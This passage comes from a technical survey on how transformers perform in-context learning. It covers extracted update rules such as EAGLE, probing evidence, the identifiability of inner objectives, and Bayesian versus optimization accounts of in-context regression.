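To find out how the optimizers adapt to large gradients, Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient at various nonzero values and computed the fixed point for each. The fixed points formed an S-shaped curve, and the update function was flatter towards the ends of the curve. A series of large gradients therefore pushes the state towards one end, which lowers the learning rate. RMSProp has the same effect because it divides each gradient by the recent size of the gradients.

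The optimizer for the digits also used different learning rates for different layers, and lower ones for biases than for weights. The paper calls this finding correlative, because the optimizer may be responding to some other factor that varies with layer and parameter type.

Later work tried to replace learned optimizers with formulas. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) fits short symbolic equations to them and points out that one can't tell from a network's weights whether its rule is simple until a short equation reproduces it. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) found that their updates differ clearly from those of stochastic gradient descent and Adam but have similarities with those of Lion, an optimizer found by an automated search over programs. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) examines when symbolic distillation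 is suitable for learned reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### Kinds of evidence in transformers

Transformers are harder to analyse in this way. They don't receive a gradient as input, so a researcher has to find out where they compute one, if they do. Each layer usually has its own weights, so there is no single function $F$ to linearize, and in a model with few layers the state has few steps in which to settle. Claims about a transformer's update rule therefore rest on several kinds of evidence.

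| Evidence | What the researcher does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | Compares the network's predictions with a known solver's | Other algorithms that give the same predictions |
| Probes | Trains a simple model to read a quantity from the activations | Whether later layers use that quantity |
| Substitution | Replaces the network, or part of it, with an extracted rule | Small differences, and inputs outside the tested range |
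| Causal intervention | Changes a weight or activation and checks the effect on the output | Parts of the network that the change doesn't affect |

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) combined the first two kinds in the first probing study of in-context regression. On noiseless prompts in eight dimensions, a 16-layer softmax transformer agreed closely with least squares and much less well with nearest-neighbour methods or a single pass of stochastic gradient descent. The best match changed with depth, from a single gradient step for one-layer networks to ridge regression for two to four layers and least squares for eight or more.

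The match with ridge regression shows the weakness of comparing outputs, which is that different algorithms can produce similar ones. Stopping gradient descent early has an effect similar to a ridge penalty, and the candidate solvers did not include gradient descent with several full steps. The networks of intermediate depth may therefore have been running gradient descent that stopped early.

Akyürek and colleagues probed for two quantities that a regression solver is likely to compute. The first is the moment vector $\sum y_i x_i$, which gives the direction of the first gradient step and also appears in the closed-form solution. The second is the least-squares weight vector. In four-dimensional problems, the probes could read the moment vector by about layer 7 and the weight vector by about layer 12. This order makes equal sense for gradient descent and a closed-form calculation, so it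 doesn't distinguish between them.

Probes with a nonlinear layer did better than linear ones, so the network doesn't store these vectors in the plain form that theoretical constructions use. The probes could also select which positions to read, and a probe this flexible might do some of the computation itself, particularly for a quantity as simple as the moment vector. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts that all had the same weight vector, so it didn't need to learn from context. Probes recovered the moments much less accurately from this network, which suggests that the probes weren't doing all of the computation in the original experiment.

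### Ten networks with similar answers

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, gives a good example of how little matching outputs can reveal. Each prompt contains 50 points scattered around a line. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the averages, $V$ for the variance of the inputs and $C$ for their covariance with the labels, the least-squares prediction at a new input $u$ is

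$$\bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar{x}) .$$

Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so it can't divide by $V$ directly. Gradient descent approximates the division over many steps. Layer normalization, a standard transformer component, offers a shortcut because it divides each token's entries by their standard deviation to give them a fixed variance. Hagiwara constructed a two-layer linear-attention network in which this standard deviation is proportional to $V$, so the normalization performs the division.

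Hagiwara then trained ten networks of the same size to output the least-squares prediction, and checked in each whether the reciprocal of the standard deviation followed $1/V$. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two networks, and ranged from about zero to 0.73 in the others. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51, and another with almost the same accuracy as the better of the two networks above 0.9 had a correlation of 0.10. Networks with the same architecture and training task thus produced similar predictions by what seem to be different calculations.

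In one of the two clear cases, Hagiwara also set every output weight to zero except the one that the construction uses. The network still produced nearly the same regression line. The small difference shows that other activations also contribute.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives another construction, which uses masked linear attention to compute the closed-form solution. Like other constructions, it doesn't establish what a transformer learns in training.

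### A two-line rule for filling in a matrix

With linear attention alone, researchers can extract the rule more directly, since the weights affect the output only through two matrix products per head. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, did this for networks that complete a low-rank matrix with a missing block:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X & X_* \\ Y & Y_* \end{pmatrix} .$$

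The network receives zeros in place of $Y_*$ and has to fill it in. This is regression in another form, where the columns of $X$ are example inputs, the columns of $Y$ are their labels, the columns of $X_*$ are queries, and $Y_*$ contains the answers. In most experiments, $X$ had 18 rows and 18 columns, with two labels per example and two queries. The matrices had condition numbers of around 1,000. Each row of the full matrix was one token, so each of a layer's two weight products was a 20-by-20 matrix.

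Lutz and colleagues simplified the trained weights step by step, checking at each stage that the predictions stayed about as good:

1. They reduced the number of heads per layer from eight to one, with little effect on the error.
2. They set small entries of the weight products to zero.
3. They rounded the remaining entries, leaving two distinct values in the query–key product and three in the value–output product.
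4. Both products were now diagonal, with only three numbers per layer that mattered. They then looked for a pattern in how these numbers changed from layer to layer.

The numbers turned out to depend on the size of the current $X$, measured by its largest singular value $\|X\|$. (The squared singular values of $X$ are the curvatures of the regression problem, up to a constant factor.) The result is a rule of two lines, which they call EAGLE:

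$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix} \left( I - \frac{\eta}{\|X\|^2}\, X^{\mathsf T} X \right), \qquad \begin{pmatrix} X_* \\ Y_* \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} X_* \\ Y_* \end{pmatrix} - \frac{\gamma}{\|X\|^2} \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix} X^{\mathsf T} X_* .$$

In the trained networks, $\eta$ was about 1 and $\gamma$ about 1.9. With one label and one query, the rule is GD++.

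To see why it works, suppose that $Y = WX$ for some unknown matrix $W$. The first line multiplies $X$ and $Y$ by the same matrix from the right, so $Y = WX$ remains true at every layer. The second line subtracts something from $X_*$ and $W$ times the same thing from $Y_*$, so the combination

$$Y_* - W X_*$$

never changes. At the start, $Y_*$ is zero. Once the repeated subtractions have reduced $X_*$ to zero, $Y_*$ must therefore equal $-W$ times the original queries. This is the missing block with its sign reversed, and the network has found it without ever computing $W$.

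How quickly $X_*$ shrinks depends on the singular values of $X$. In a direction with singular value $\sigma$, each layer multiplies $X_*$ by $1 - \gamma \sigma^2 / \|X\|^2$, which is close to one if $\sigma$ is small, so $X_*$ shrinks slowly in that direction. The first line of the rule corrects this as GD++ does, by multiplying each singular value by $1 - \eta \sigma^2 / \|X\|^2$. This evens out the singular values from layer to layer until one step size suits every direction.

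Lutz and colleagues prove second-order convergence for this rule, but with $\eta = 1/3$ and $\gamma = 1$ instead of the trained values. The difference matters because if $\eta$ were exactly 1 and $\|X\|$ were the true largest singular value, the first layer would reduce that singular value to zero. The network would then lose all information in that direction while 90 percent of the query there was still unprocessed.

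The trained network usually avoids this because each layer stores a constant instead of measuring $\|X\|$ for each prompt. The constant roughly matches the largest $\|X\|$ in a training batch of 1,024 prompts, and most prompts stay well below it. The theorem thus covers an idealized version of the algorithm that recomputes the norm for every input. The stored constant may also explain occasional spikes in the training loss, which Lutz and colleagues interpret as failures to converge on prompts with an unusually large $\|X\|$.

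To check the extracted rule, they compared its intermediate states with the network's at each layer. The mean squared difference per entry was at most 0.00053, or about half a percent of the mean square of the entries in the matrices they generated (about 0.1). This is much stronger evidence than a match of final outputs, because an algorithm that reached the same answer another way would have different intermediate states. The rule accounts for nearly all of the computation, but it may not explain the network's remaining errors, because the network's own squared error was also small, at about 0.001.

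The same rule appeared under three kinds of restriction on the network:

- **No restriction.** Every head had access to the whole matrix, and the rule took the form above.
- **Distributed data.** Each head had access to only one machine's share of the examples. Every machine applied the same rule to its own share, and the network averaged the results for $X_*$ and $Y_*$. The architecture would have allowed the machines to exchange all their data, but they passed on only these two blocks.
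- **Limited computation.** The query and key matrices had rank 5. The network then applied the rule to $XS$, where $S$ is a projection that compresses the 18 examples into five combinations and looks like a random one. Reproducing the activations of such a network requires its particular $S$, so the rule is less compact here.

Lutz and colleagues object to calling the algorithm gradient descent. The network never receives a parameter matrix to optimize, and the first line of the rule, suitably rescaled, is a form of Newton–Schulz iteration. But they also give an equivalent version that keeps an explicit estimate of $W$ and updates it by

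$$W \leftarrow W - \frac{\gamma}{\|X\|^2}\,(W X - Y)\, X^{\mathsf T} .$$

This is a gradient step on the squared error of the current, transformed examples. Both versions make the same predictions, so they differ only in how they describe the computation.

### Four numbers for unknown noise

Vladymyrov and colleagues gave linear transformers a problem that GD++ can't solve well. Each prompt had 20 examples in ten dimensions, and the labels contained noise whose standard deviation $\sigma$ differed from prompt to prompt. The best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty proportional to $\sigma^2$, but the network isn't given $\sigma$ and has to estimate it from the examples.

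They trained networks with unrestricted weights and networks whose weight matrices had to be diagonal. Because all input coordinates are interchangeable, a diagonal layer has only four effective numbers. With $A$ and $b$ as before and $m$ for the mean squared label, all computed from the current examples, the layer's update is

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \omega_{xx} A x_i + \omega_{xy}\, y_i\, b , \qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i + \omega_{yx}\, b \cdot x_i + \omega_{yy}\, m\, y_i .$$

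GD++ uses only $\omega_{yx}$, which takes the gradient step, and $\omega_{xx}$, which improves the conditioning. In the experiments, its error was close to that of ridge regression with one fixed penalty for all prompts.

The number $\omega_{yy}$ rescales the labels according to their size. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares solution by about $n/(n + \sigma^2)$, which for 20 examples is 0.95 if $\sigma = 1$ and 0.69 if $\sigma = 3$. The mean squared label in ten dimensions averages $10 + \sigma^2$, or 11 and 19 in these two cases. A negative $\omega_{yy}$ therefore shrinks the labels more in noisy prompts, just as ridge regression shrinks the solution more. The mean squared label is a crude estimate of the noise, because a long weight vector also produces large labels.

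The number $\omega_{xy}$ provides a better estimate. It mixes each example's label into its input, and Vladymyrov and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this multiplies the length of the next gradient step by

$$1 - c \sum_i r_i^2$$

for some constant $c$, where $r_i$ are the errors that least squares leaves on the examples. These errors depend on the noise but not on the length of the weight vector. When $c$ is positive, the network takes shorter steps on noisier prompts, which has a similar effect to stopping early.

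The same mixing also gives the network something like momentum. After several layers, the input of each example has the form $Mx_i + y_i u$, with the same matrix $M$ and vector $u$ for all examples. The vector $u$ accumulates gradients, and the implicit weights $w$ then move along it, roughly as in

$$u \leftarrow (1 - \beta)\, u + \nabla f(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\, u .$$

The exact formulas use matrices instead of $\beta$ and $\eta$ and include some additional terms. The example inputs thus store the velocity.

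When $\sigma$ varied uniformly between zero and a maximum of 4 or more, a four-layer network was enough to beat ridge regression with a standard noise estimate. Networks with five or more layers matched or beat ridge regression with an estimate tuned for the problem. Computing the standard estimate by gradient descent would take about 100 iterations.

But this is weaker evidence about unrestricted networks than the extraction of EAGLE, because the four-number networks were trained separately. They show that four numbers per layer are enough for a good algorithm, but a network with full matrices may use a different one. For uniformly distributed noise, the two types performed about equally well, although Vladymyrov and colleagues suspect that they still differ. When $\sigma$ was always either 1 or 3 during training, the unrestricted networks had lower errors than the four-number networks at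 those two noise levels and higher errors at others.

### Sixteen numbers per head

Von Oswald and colleagues compressed the weights of six-layer linear transformers after training them to predict sequences from linear dynamical systems. Each token already combined the current and previous elements of the sequence. The weight products had 3,200 entries per head, arranged in blocks that were close to multiples of the identity. The researchers replaced each block with its average diagonal value, which left 16 numbers per head.

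As training progressed, the full network's loss approached that of the compressed one. Averaging the two networks' weights hardly changed the loss. This is a useful check because networks with similar outputs can have unrelated weights, and averaging such weights usually ruins the predictions.

A short formula isn't necessarily easy to understand, however. Von Oswald and colleagues called theirs convoluted and couldn't match it exactly to an algorithm they had constructed by hand. In that algorithm, the layers first approximate the preconditioned input

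$$\left( \sum_{t' < t} s_{t'} s_{t'}^{\mathsf T} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I \right)^{-1} s_t$$

with Chebyshev iteration, an accelerated method for linear systems. A single gradient step then gives the regularized least-squares prediction. (Here $1/\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.)

Von Oswald and colleagues therefore looked for signs of optimization by training linear probes on each layer, one to predict the next element of the sequence and one to recover the preconditioned input. Both probes became more accurate with depth and with longer contexts. In the hand-built algorithm, the prediction improves only in the final step, but in the trained networks it improved gradually. They concluded that training had found a hybrid algorithm that reduces the inner loss while improving its conditioning. EAGLE has the same structure.

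The probe for the preconditioned input gives more specific evidence than the probe for the next element. Almost any network that refines its prediction from layer to layer would pass the next-element test, including one that retrieves similar cases from the context. A retrieval mechanism would not need the preconditioned input, which depends on an inverse built from all the earlier elements. The probe has the same weights for all sequences, so the information about this inverse must come from the activations. However, the probe can't show that later layers use the preconditioned input.

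Both probes gave similar results in standard transformers with softmax attention and feedforward layers. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that, as contexts got longer, the error of three- and seven-layer versions of these transformers fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the hand-built algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm to minimize error, not to match the network, which makes the agreement more convincing than a fitted curve. Still, two different solvers would also have similar error curves if both were close to the best possible for a given number of steps.

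### Interventions, and the restriction to linear attention

Most interventions so far have removed or replaced a part of the network. For example, Hagiwara zeroed output weights, and von Oswald and colleagues replaced a softmax layer with a linear one. Such tests show that a part is sufficient or that its exact form doesn't matter. A more demanding test would be to change an intermediate value and predict the new output.

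In EAGLE, $Y_* - WX_*$ stays constant, so adding a vector $v$ to a query at any layer should change the final answer by $Wv$, as long as the remaining layers are enough to reduce the query to zero. This prediction holds for every prompt and every $v$, and a network that stored its answer another way would be unlikely to satisfy it.

Clean extraction has worked mostly for linear attention, which is the main limitation of this research. All three extracted or compressed algorithms come from networks without softmax, layer normalization or feedforward layers, so their weights reduce to a few matrix products that a researcher can round and multiply out. Lutz and colleagues list nonlinear settings as an open problem. Hagiwara's networks added only layer normalization, yet ten training runs seemed to produce several different solutions.

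Even linear attention can produce the same output from different internal representations, so the weights of two equivalent networks may look unrelated. Hagiwara penalized the input and output weights to push the unnecessary ones to zero, but found similar variety without the penalty. For softmax transformers, the evidence is still mainly probes, error curves, convergence rates and the replacement of single layers. This evidence suggests that they do something similar to the linear networks, but it doesn't provide a formula that reproduces their activations from layer to layer.

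## How to identify the inner objective

Even a formula that reproduces a network's activations at every layer doesn't determine what the network minimizes, because the same steps can be plain gradient descent on one loss and preconditioned gradient descent on another. To tell such losses apart, one has to look at where the steps lead on prompts for which the losses have different minima.

### Identical steps on different losses

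Suppose a solver has two weights and approaches a minimum $w^*$. On a quadratic loss with curvature matrix $A$ and preconditioner $P$, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w - P A\,(w - w^*) .$$

The path depends only on the product $PA$, and different pairs $(P, A)$ can have the same product. In the table, $\mathrm{diag}(a, b)$ is the matrix with $a$ and $b$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Solver | Curvature $A$ | Preconditioner $P$ | Product $PA$ |
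|---|---|---|---|
| First | diag(1, 4) | diag(0.1, 0.1) | diag(0.1, 0.4) |
| Second | diag(4, 1) | diag(0.025, 0.4) | diag(0.1, 0.4) |

Both solvers remove 10 percent of the error in the first weight and 40 percent of the error in the second at every step. From the same starting point, they follow the same path to the same minimum. But an error in the second weight adds four times as much to the first loss as an equal error in the first weight, and only a quarter as much to the second loss.

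Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show how general the problem is. Let $g$ be any update and $y$ the negative gradient of any loss. If the two have a positive inner product, so that a small step along $g$ lowers the loss, one can write down the matrix

$$M = \frac{y\,y^{\mathsf T}}{y \cdot g} + \sum_i u_i u_i^{\mathsf T} ,$$

where the vectors $u_i$ span the directions perpendicular to $g$. Multiplying $M$ by $g$ removes the sum and leaves $Mg = y$, so $g = M^{-1} y$. The matrix is symmetric, and $x^{\mathsf T} M x$ is positive for every nonzero $x$. It could be zero only if $x$ were perpendicular to $y$ and to every $u_i$, but a vector perpendicular to every $u_i$ is a multiple of $g$, which is not perpendicular to $y$. The update is therefore a gradient step with the preconditioner $M^{-1}$. This is natural gradient descent, and $M$ is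 its metric, which defines distances between parameters.

The argument covers every step that lowers a convex loss such as least squares, and for other losses the steps must be small enough. Shoji and colleagues note that their setting includes in-context learning, with layers in place of time steps. But the matrix $M$ can change with every step and every prompt, so finding only that a network's steps are preconditioned gradient steps on some loss shows no more than that the loss falls. The experiments on linear attention were more informative because one fixed matrix per layer worked for all prompts.

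For continuous motion, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proved the corresponding theorem. A strict Lyapunov function is one that decreases along a flow wherever the flow is not at rest. If a flow has such a function, there is a metric, defined wherever the flow is moving, in which the flow is exactly the gradient flow of that function. For example, the flow

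$$\dot\theta_1 = -\theta_1 - \theta_2 , \qquad \dot\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \theta_2$$

spirals into the origin. It is not the plain gradient flow of any loss, because gradient flows don't rotate. But it constantly lowers $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$, and also $\theta_1^2 + 2\theta_2^2$ and infinitely many other functions. By the theorem, it is a gradient flow of each of them. The slightly rotated steps that Ott found in two-layer networks are therefore compatible with many inner objectives too.

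One might prefer the loss that needs the least distorting metric. Shoji and colleagues derive the smallest possible condition number of $M$ from the angle $\psi$ between the update and the negative gradient:

$$\kappa(M) = \frac{1 + |\sin\psi|}{1 - |\sin\psi|} .$$

This is 1 if the two are parallel, 3 if they are 30 degrees apart and about 14 at 60 degrees. But trained transformers do use preconditioners. In the deeper networks of Ahn and colleagues, each layer's preconditioner came close to a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, so on long prompts $PA$ was close to a multiple of the identity. The least distorting description is then plain gradient descent on $\tfrac12\|w - w^*\|^2$, a loss with the same curvature in every direction. That description would miss that the layers compute the gradient of a different loss, the squared error on the examples.

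### Goals and planning

People who try to infer goals from behaviour have the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a choice of action for every situation. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ completely still knows only that $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function is compatible with this, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. They give three trivial explanations that fit every policy:

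- a planner that always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of one for whatever the agent does and zero for anything else
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Any sensible explanation $(p, R)$ also has a twin with the opposite reward $-R$ and a planner that works against whatever reward it receives.

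Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the trivial ones contain little else. The twin needs only two extra minus signs. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is longer than the trivial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language.

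They also distinguish three kinds of ambiguity, each with a counterpart in internal optimizers. The first is scale. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is optimal, just as doubling a loss and halving the step size doesn't change the steps of gradient descent. The second arises when an agent always acts optimally but has been observed in too few environments. Observing it in more can identify its reward, just as more prompts can reveal the loss of a solver that always reaches its minimum. The third arises when the agent may be irrational, and here more observations may not help. A transformer with few layers presents the same problem, because its answer depends on both the inner loss and how far the solver got.

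Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions that can't be derived from observation. Researchers who study internal optimizers also make such assumptions. For example, they assume that layers move downhill on the inner loss, which excludes the twin, and that the loss is a sum over the examples. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, they can read and change the network's activations. But activations alone may not be enough to identify the inner loss, since the two solvers in the table took identical steps.

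### Prompts on which the losses disagree

If a loss has a single minimum and a solver runs until it converges, its answer doesn't depend on the preconditioner. The end point depends only on the loss, so it can help identify the loss if the candidates have different minima. On a noiseless prompt with enough examples, a single weight vector fits every example exactly, and it minimizes squared error, absolute error and any weighted version of either. A transformer's close match with least squares on such prompts therefore doesn't show that it minimizes squared error.

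Conflicting labels for the same input distinguish the candidate objectives. Suppose a prompt has three examples, all with the input $x = 1$ and with labels 0, 0 and 9. The prediction for a query at $x = 1$ then equals the fitted weight.

| Solver | Labels 0, 0, 9 | The same examples twice | Labels 0, 0, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Huber loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
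| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 2.25 | 2.57 | 22.5 |
| Two gradient steps of size 0.5 on the squared error | 2.25 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

Minimizing squared error gives the mean of the labels, and minimizing absolute error gives the median. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold, here 1, and linear beyond it, so one extreme label has little influence. Ridge regression adds $w^2$ to the sum of the squared errors, which gives $9/(3+1) = 2.25$. Two gradient steps on the unpenalized loss also give 2.25, because each halves the distance to 3, so we can't use the first prompt to tell a penalty from early stopping. Repeating the examples changes the ridge answer, because the penalty then has less weight relative to the data, but not the gradient-descent answer, because the average loss and its gradient stay the same.

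An answer of 3 wouldn't prove that the loss is squared error either. The Poisson loss, which statisticians use for counts, sums $wx - y \log(wx)$ over the examples and also gives 3. Prompts whose examples have different inputs can distinguish the two losses. For the examples $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 6)$, squared error gives a weight of 1.9 and the Poisson loss gives 1.75.

A systematic search for the inner objective could proceed as follows:

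1. List the candidate losses and solvers, including solvers that stop early and alternatives such as retrieval.
2. Calculate their answers on many kinds of prompts, and select prompts on which the answers differ by more than the network's usual error.
3. Measure the network's induced weights on these prompts and compare them with those of each candidate.
4. Change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the remaining candidate predicts.

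Akyürek and colleagues did a version of the first three steps. They measured the squared difference between two solvers' predictions and the squared distance between their induced weights. To distinguish ridge regression from least squares, they used eight-dimensional problems with noisy labels and compared predictions on prompts with fewer than eight examples. They varied the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of the true weights. In every case, the ridge penalty that best matched the transformer was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, which is also the penalty with the lowest expected error. Theory fixed this value in advance, so the match is good evidence that the inner objective includes a penalty of that size. The evidence that the objective uses squared error is weaker, because the comparison included only regularized least-squares models.

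Prompts that distinguish between candidate objectives should still resemble the training prompts. A transformer trained on random Gaussian inputs has practically never processed three identical inputs with the labels 0, 0 and 90. If its answer matches no candidate, it may be failing because the input is unfamiliar.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, found prompts that are both typical and discriminating. They trained transformers on complex regression problems, in which all $d$ weights are random, and simple ones, in which the second half of the weights are zero. For a simple problem with $d = 20$ and a prompt of 15 examples, least squares on the first ten input coordinates fits the examples exactly and recovers the true weights. The shortest solution with all twenty weights also fits the examples exactly, but its average squared error on new queries is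 about a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

On simple prompts, the transformers' predictions were much closer to the ten-weight solution, while on complex prompts they followed the twenty-weight solution. As a control, Deora and colleagues trained networks only on complex problems. These networks showed no preference for the simpler solution, so the preference came from the mixture of training problems and not from the architecture alone.

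A test that Deora and colleagues ran on GPT-4 shows how easily a prompt can fail to distinguish between the rules a model might be using. The inputs were strings of five to seven bits. The simple rule copies the first bit, and the complex rule takes the majority of three chosen bits. When both rules fitted the examples, GPT-4 mostly followed the simple one. When only the complex rule fitted, its answers agreed more with that rule. But in this second set of prompts, the two rules disagreed on every example and on the query. Because there were only two possible labels, the opposite of the first bit was always correct, so GPT-4 could have used that rule without learning the majority.

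For the fourth step, a researcher could test a prediction of von Oswald and colleagues' construction, in which each example's label slot contains its current residual. Subtracting $\Delta \cdot x_j$ from the slot of every token $j$, including the query, is equivalent to moving the temporary weights by $\Delta$. If the later layers are minimizing the loss, they should undo most of the shift, fastest in the directions with the largest curvature. Changing only the query's slot should instead shift the final answer by the amount of the change, because no layer uses that slot to compute a correction. A network that adds up corrections computed in advance would not recover in either case.

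### Bayesian inference as a rival description

Many researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the training distribution provides a prior over tasks, the prompt provides evidence, and the network predicts the average answer under the resulting posterior. We should expect this because, given a prompt $D$ and a query $x$, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, D]$. A perfectly trained network must output this mean, whatever algorithm it uses. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) likewise describes a model with unlimited training data and compute as a Bayesian predictor.

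In Gaussian regression, this account and the optimization account predict the same outputs. If the true weights have variance $\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior density of $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left( -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[ \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,\|w\|^2 \right] \right) .$$

The bracket contains the ridge loss with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so the ridge solution is the most probable $w$. It is also the posterior mean, because a Gaussian distribution peaks at its mean. The noise experiment of Akyürek and colleagues therefore supports both accounts equally. The ridge answer of 2.25 for the labels 0, 0 and 9 is also the Bayesian answer if $\sigma = \tau$.

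With other priors, the most probable value and the mean can differ. Suppose a weight is either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the prompt contains a single noisy label $y$ at $x = 1$. The posterior mean is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. For $y = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the mean is 0.46 and the most probable weight is 1.

Even here, the outputs don't rule out an optimizer. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, review a result about denoising, the task of recovering an unknown from one noisy measurement. If the noise is Gaussian, the posterior mean under any prior is also the solution of some penalized least-squares problem. The penalty usually differs from the one that the true prior would suggest. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) writes the condition for such a penalty $\phi$ as

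$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid y] = \arg\min_{w} \left\{ \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}(y - w)^2 + \phi(w) \right\} .$$

For the weight of $\pm 1$, solving this condition gives a penalty with the slope

$$\phi'(w) = \operatorname{artanh}(w) - \frac{w}{\sigma^2} .$$

At a single noise level, a Bayesian predictor and an optimizer with this penalty give identical answers. But the penalty's slope depends on $\sigma$, so an optimizer with a fixed penalty would not match the posterior mean at a second noise level. With a Gaussian prior, the slope is $w/\tau^2$ at every noise level, so testing at a second level would not distinguish the two. *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?* (2026) studies this question. The denoising results don't automatically extend to regression with several inputs.

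The experiments of Deora and colleagues fit the Bayesian account more naturally. Their ideal predictor averages the ten-weight and twenty-weight solutions according to the posterior probability of each kind of problem. If a rule with ten weights fits 15 examples exactly, the problem is almost certainly the simpler kind, because labels generated from twenty random weights would almost never allow such a fit. No single ridge penalty produces this behavior, so an optimizer would have to solve two least-squares problems and choose between them. Such a choice is possible in principle, since *Learning Source Structure* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a transformer can run several statistical procedures and select among them by validation.

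Deora and colleagues found the same preference in Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. In an order-$s$ chain, it depends on the last $s$ symbols. For a sequence of length $T$ with $V$ possible symbols, the log-probability of the sequence under order $s$ is approximately

$$(\text{log-likelihood of the best fit}) - \frac{V^s (V-1)}{2} \log T .$$

With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free parameters and an order-3 chain has 54. If both fit a sequence of 300 symbols about equally well, the second term, which penalizes free parameters, favours order 1 by a factor of roughly $e^{137}$. Transformers trained on a mixture of these two orders identified the right one and used that order's statistics to predict the next symbol.

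Other experiments support the Bayesian account. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on 12.8 million five-dimensional prompts came within a mean squared difference of 0.01 of the ideal Bayesian prediction, and its induced weights behaved like the Bayesian ones. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), a Bayesian model that weighs a memorizing predictor against a generalizing one predicted transformers' outputs well across 72 sets of 11 training runs.

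*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that natural-language tasks can't show whether a network computes a posterior internally or uses learned heuristics, because nobody knows the correct posterior for these tasks. *Learning Source Structure* adds that low average loss isn't enough to show Bayesian behaviour. It uses sequences with a known prior, calculates the correct prediction after every token, and checks both the network's loss and its response to controlled interventions.

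The two accounts may also describe different aspects of the same network. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a hypothesis that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent, and that larger ones come closer because they can take more steps. The accounts then predict different errors for shallow networks. A solver that hasn't converged should make its largest errors in the directions where the loss is flattest, whereas a Bayesian predictor shrinks its estimate in each direction according to the prior and the noise. The predictions can also differ outside the training distribution. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* found that transformers can generalize to kinds of functions absent from training, and that this involves departing from the Bayesian predictor.

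### Statistical tests

A related account treats in-context classification as a statistical test. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on prompts with labelled points from two Gaussian distributions. The network has to decide which distribution a new point, the query, came from. If the distributions are known, the best test compares the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the query's probability densities under the two distributions, with a threshold.

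In their first task, the distributions have equal spread and are centred at $k + \mu$ and $k - \mu$, where the shift $k$ and the direction $\mu$ vary between prompts. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$2\,\mu \cdot (x - k) .$$

With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, one gradient step from zero on a linear model gives weights proportional to the average of $y_i x_i$, which approaches $\mu$ as the prompt gets longer. So the gradient step and the optimal test make the same decisions when $k = 0$, but when $k$ is large, the gradient step does not correct for the shift.

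In the second task, both distributions are centred at zero and differ only in spread, so the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches zero and a gradient step on the raw inputs learns nothing. The optimal test uses the squared length of the query. The transformer classified 83.0 percent of queries correctly, compared with 84.0 percent for an oracle that used the true parameters. The transformer therefore can't have been fitting a linear model to the raw inputs, though it could have fitted one to squared inputs.

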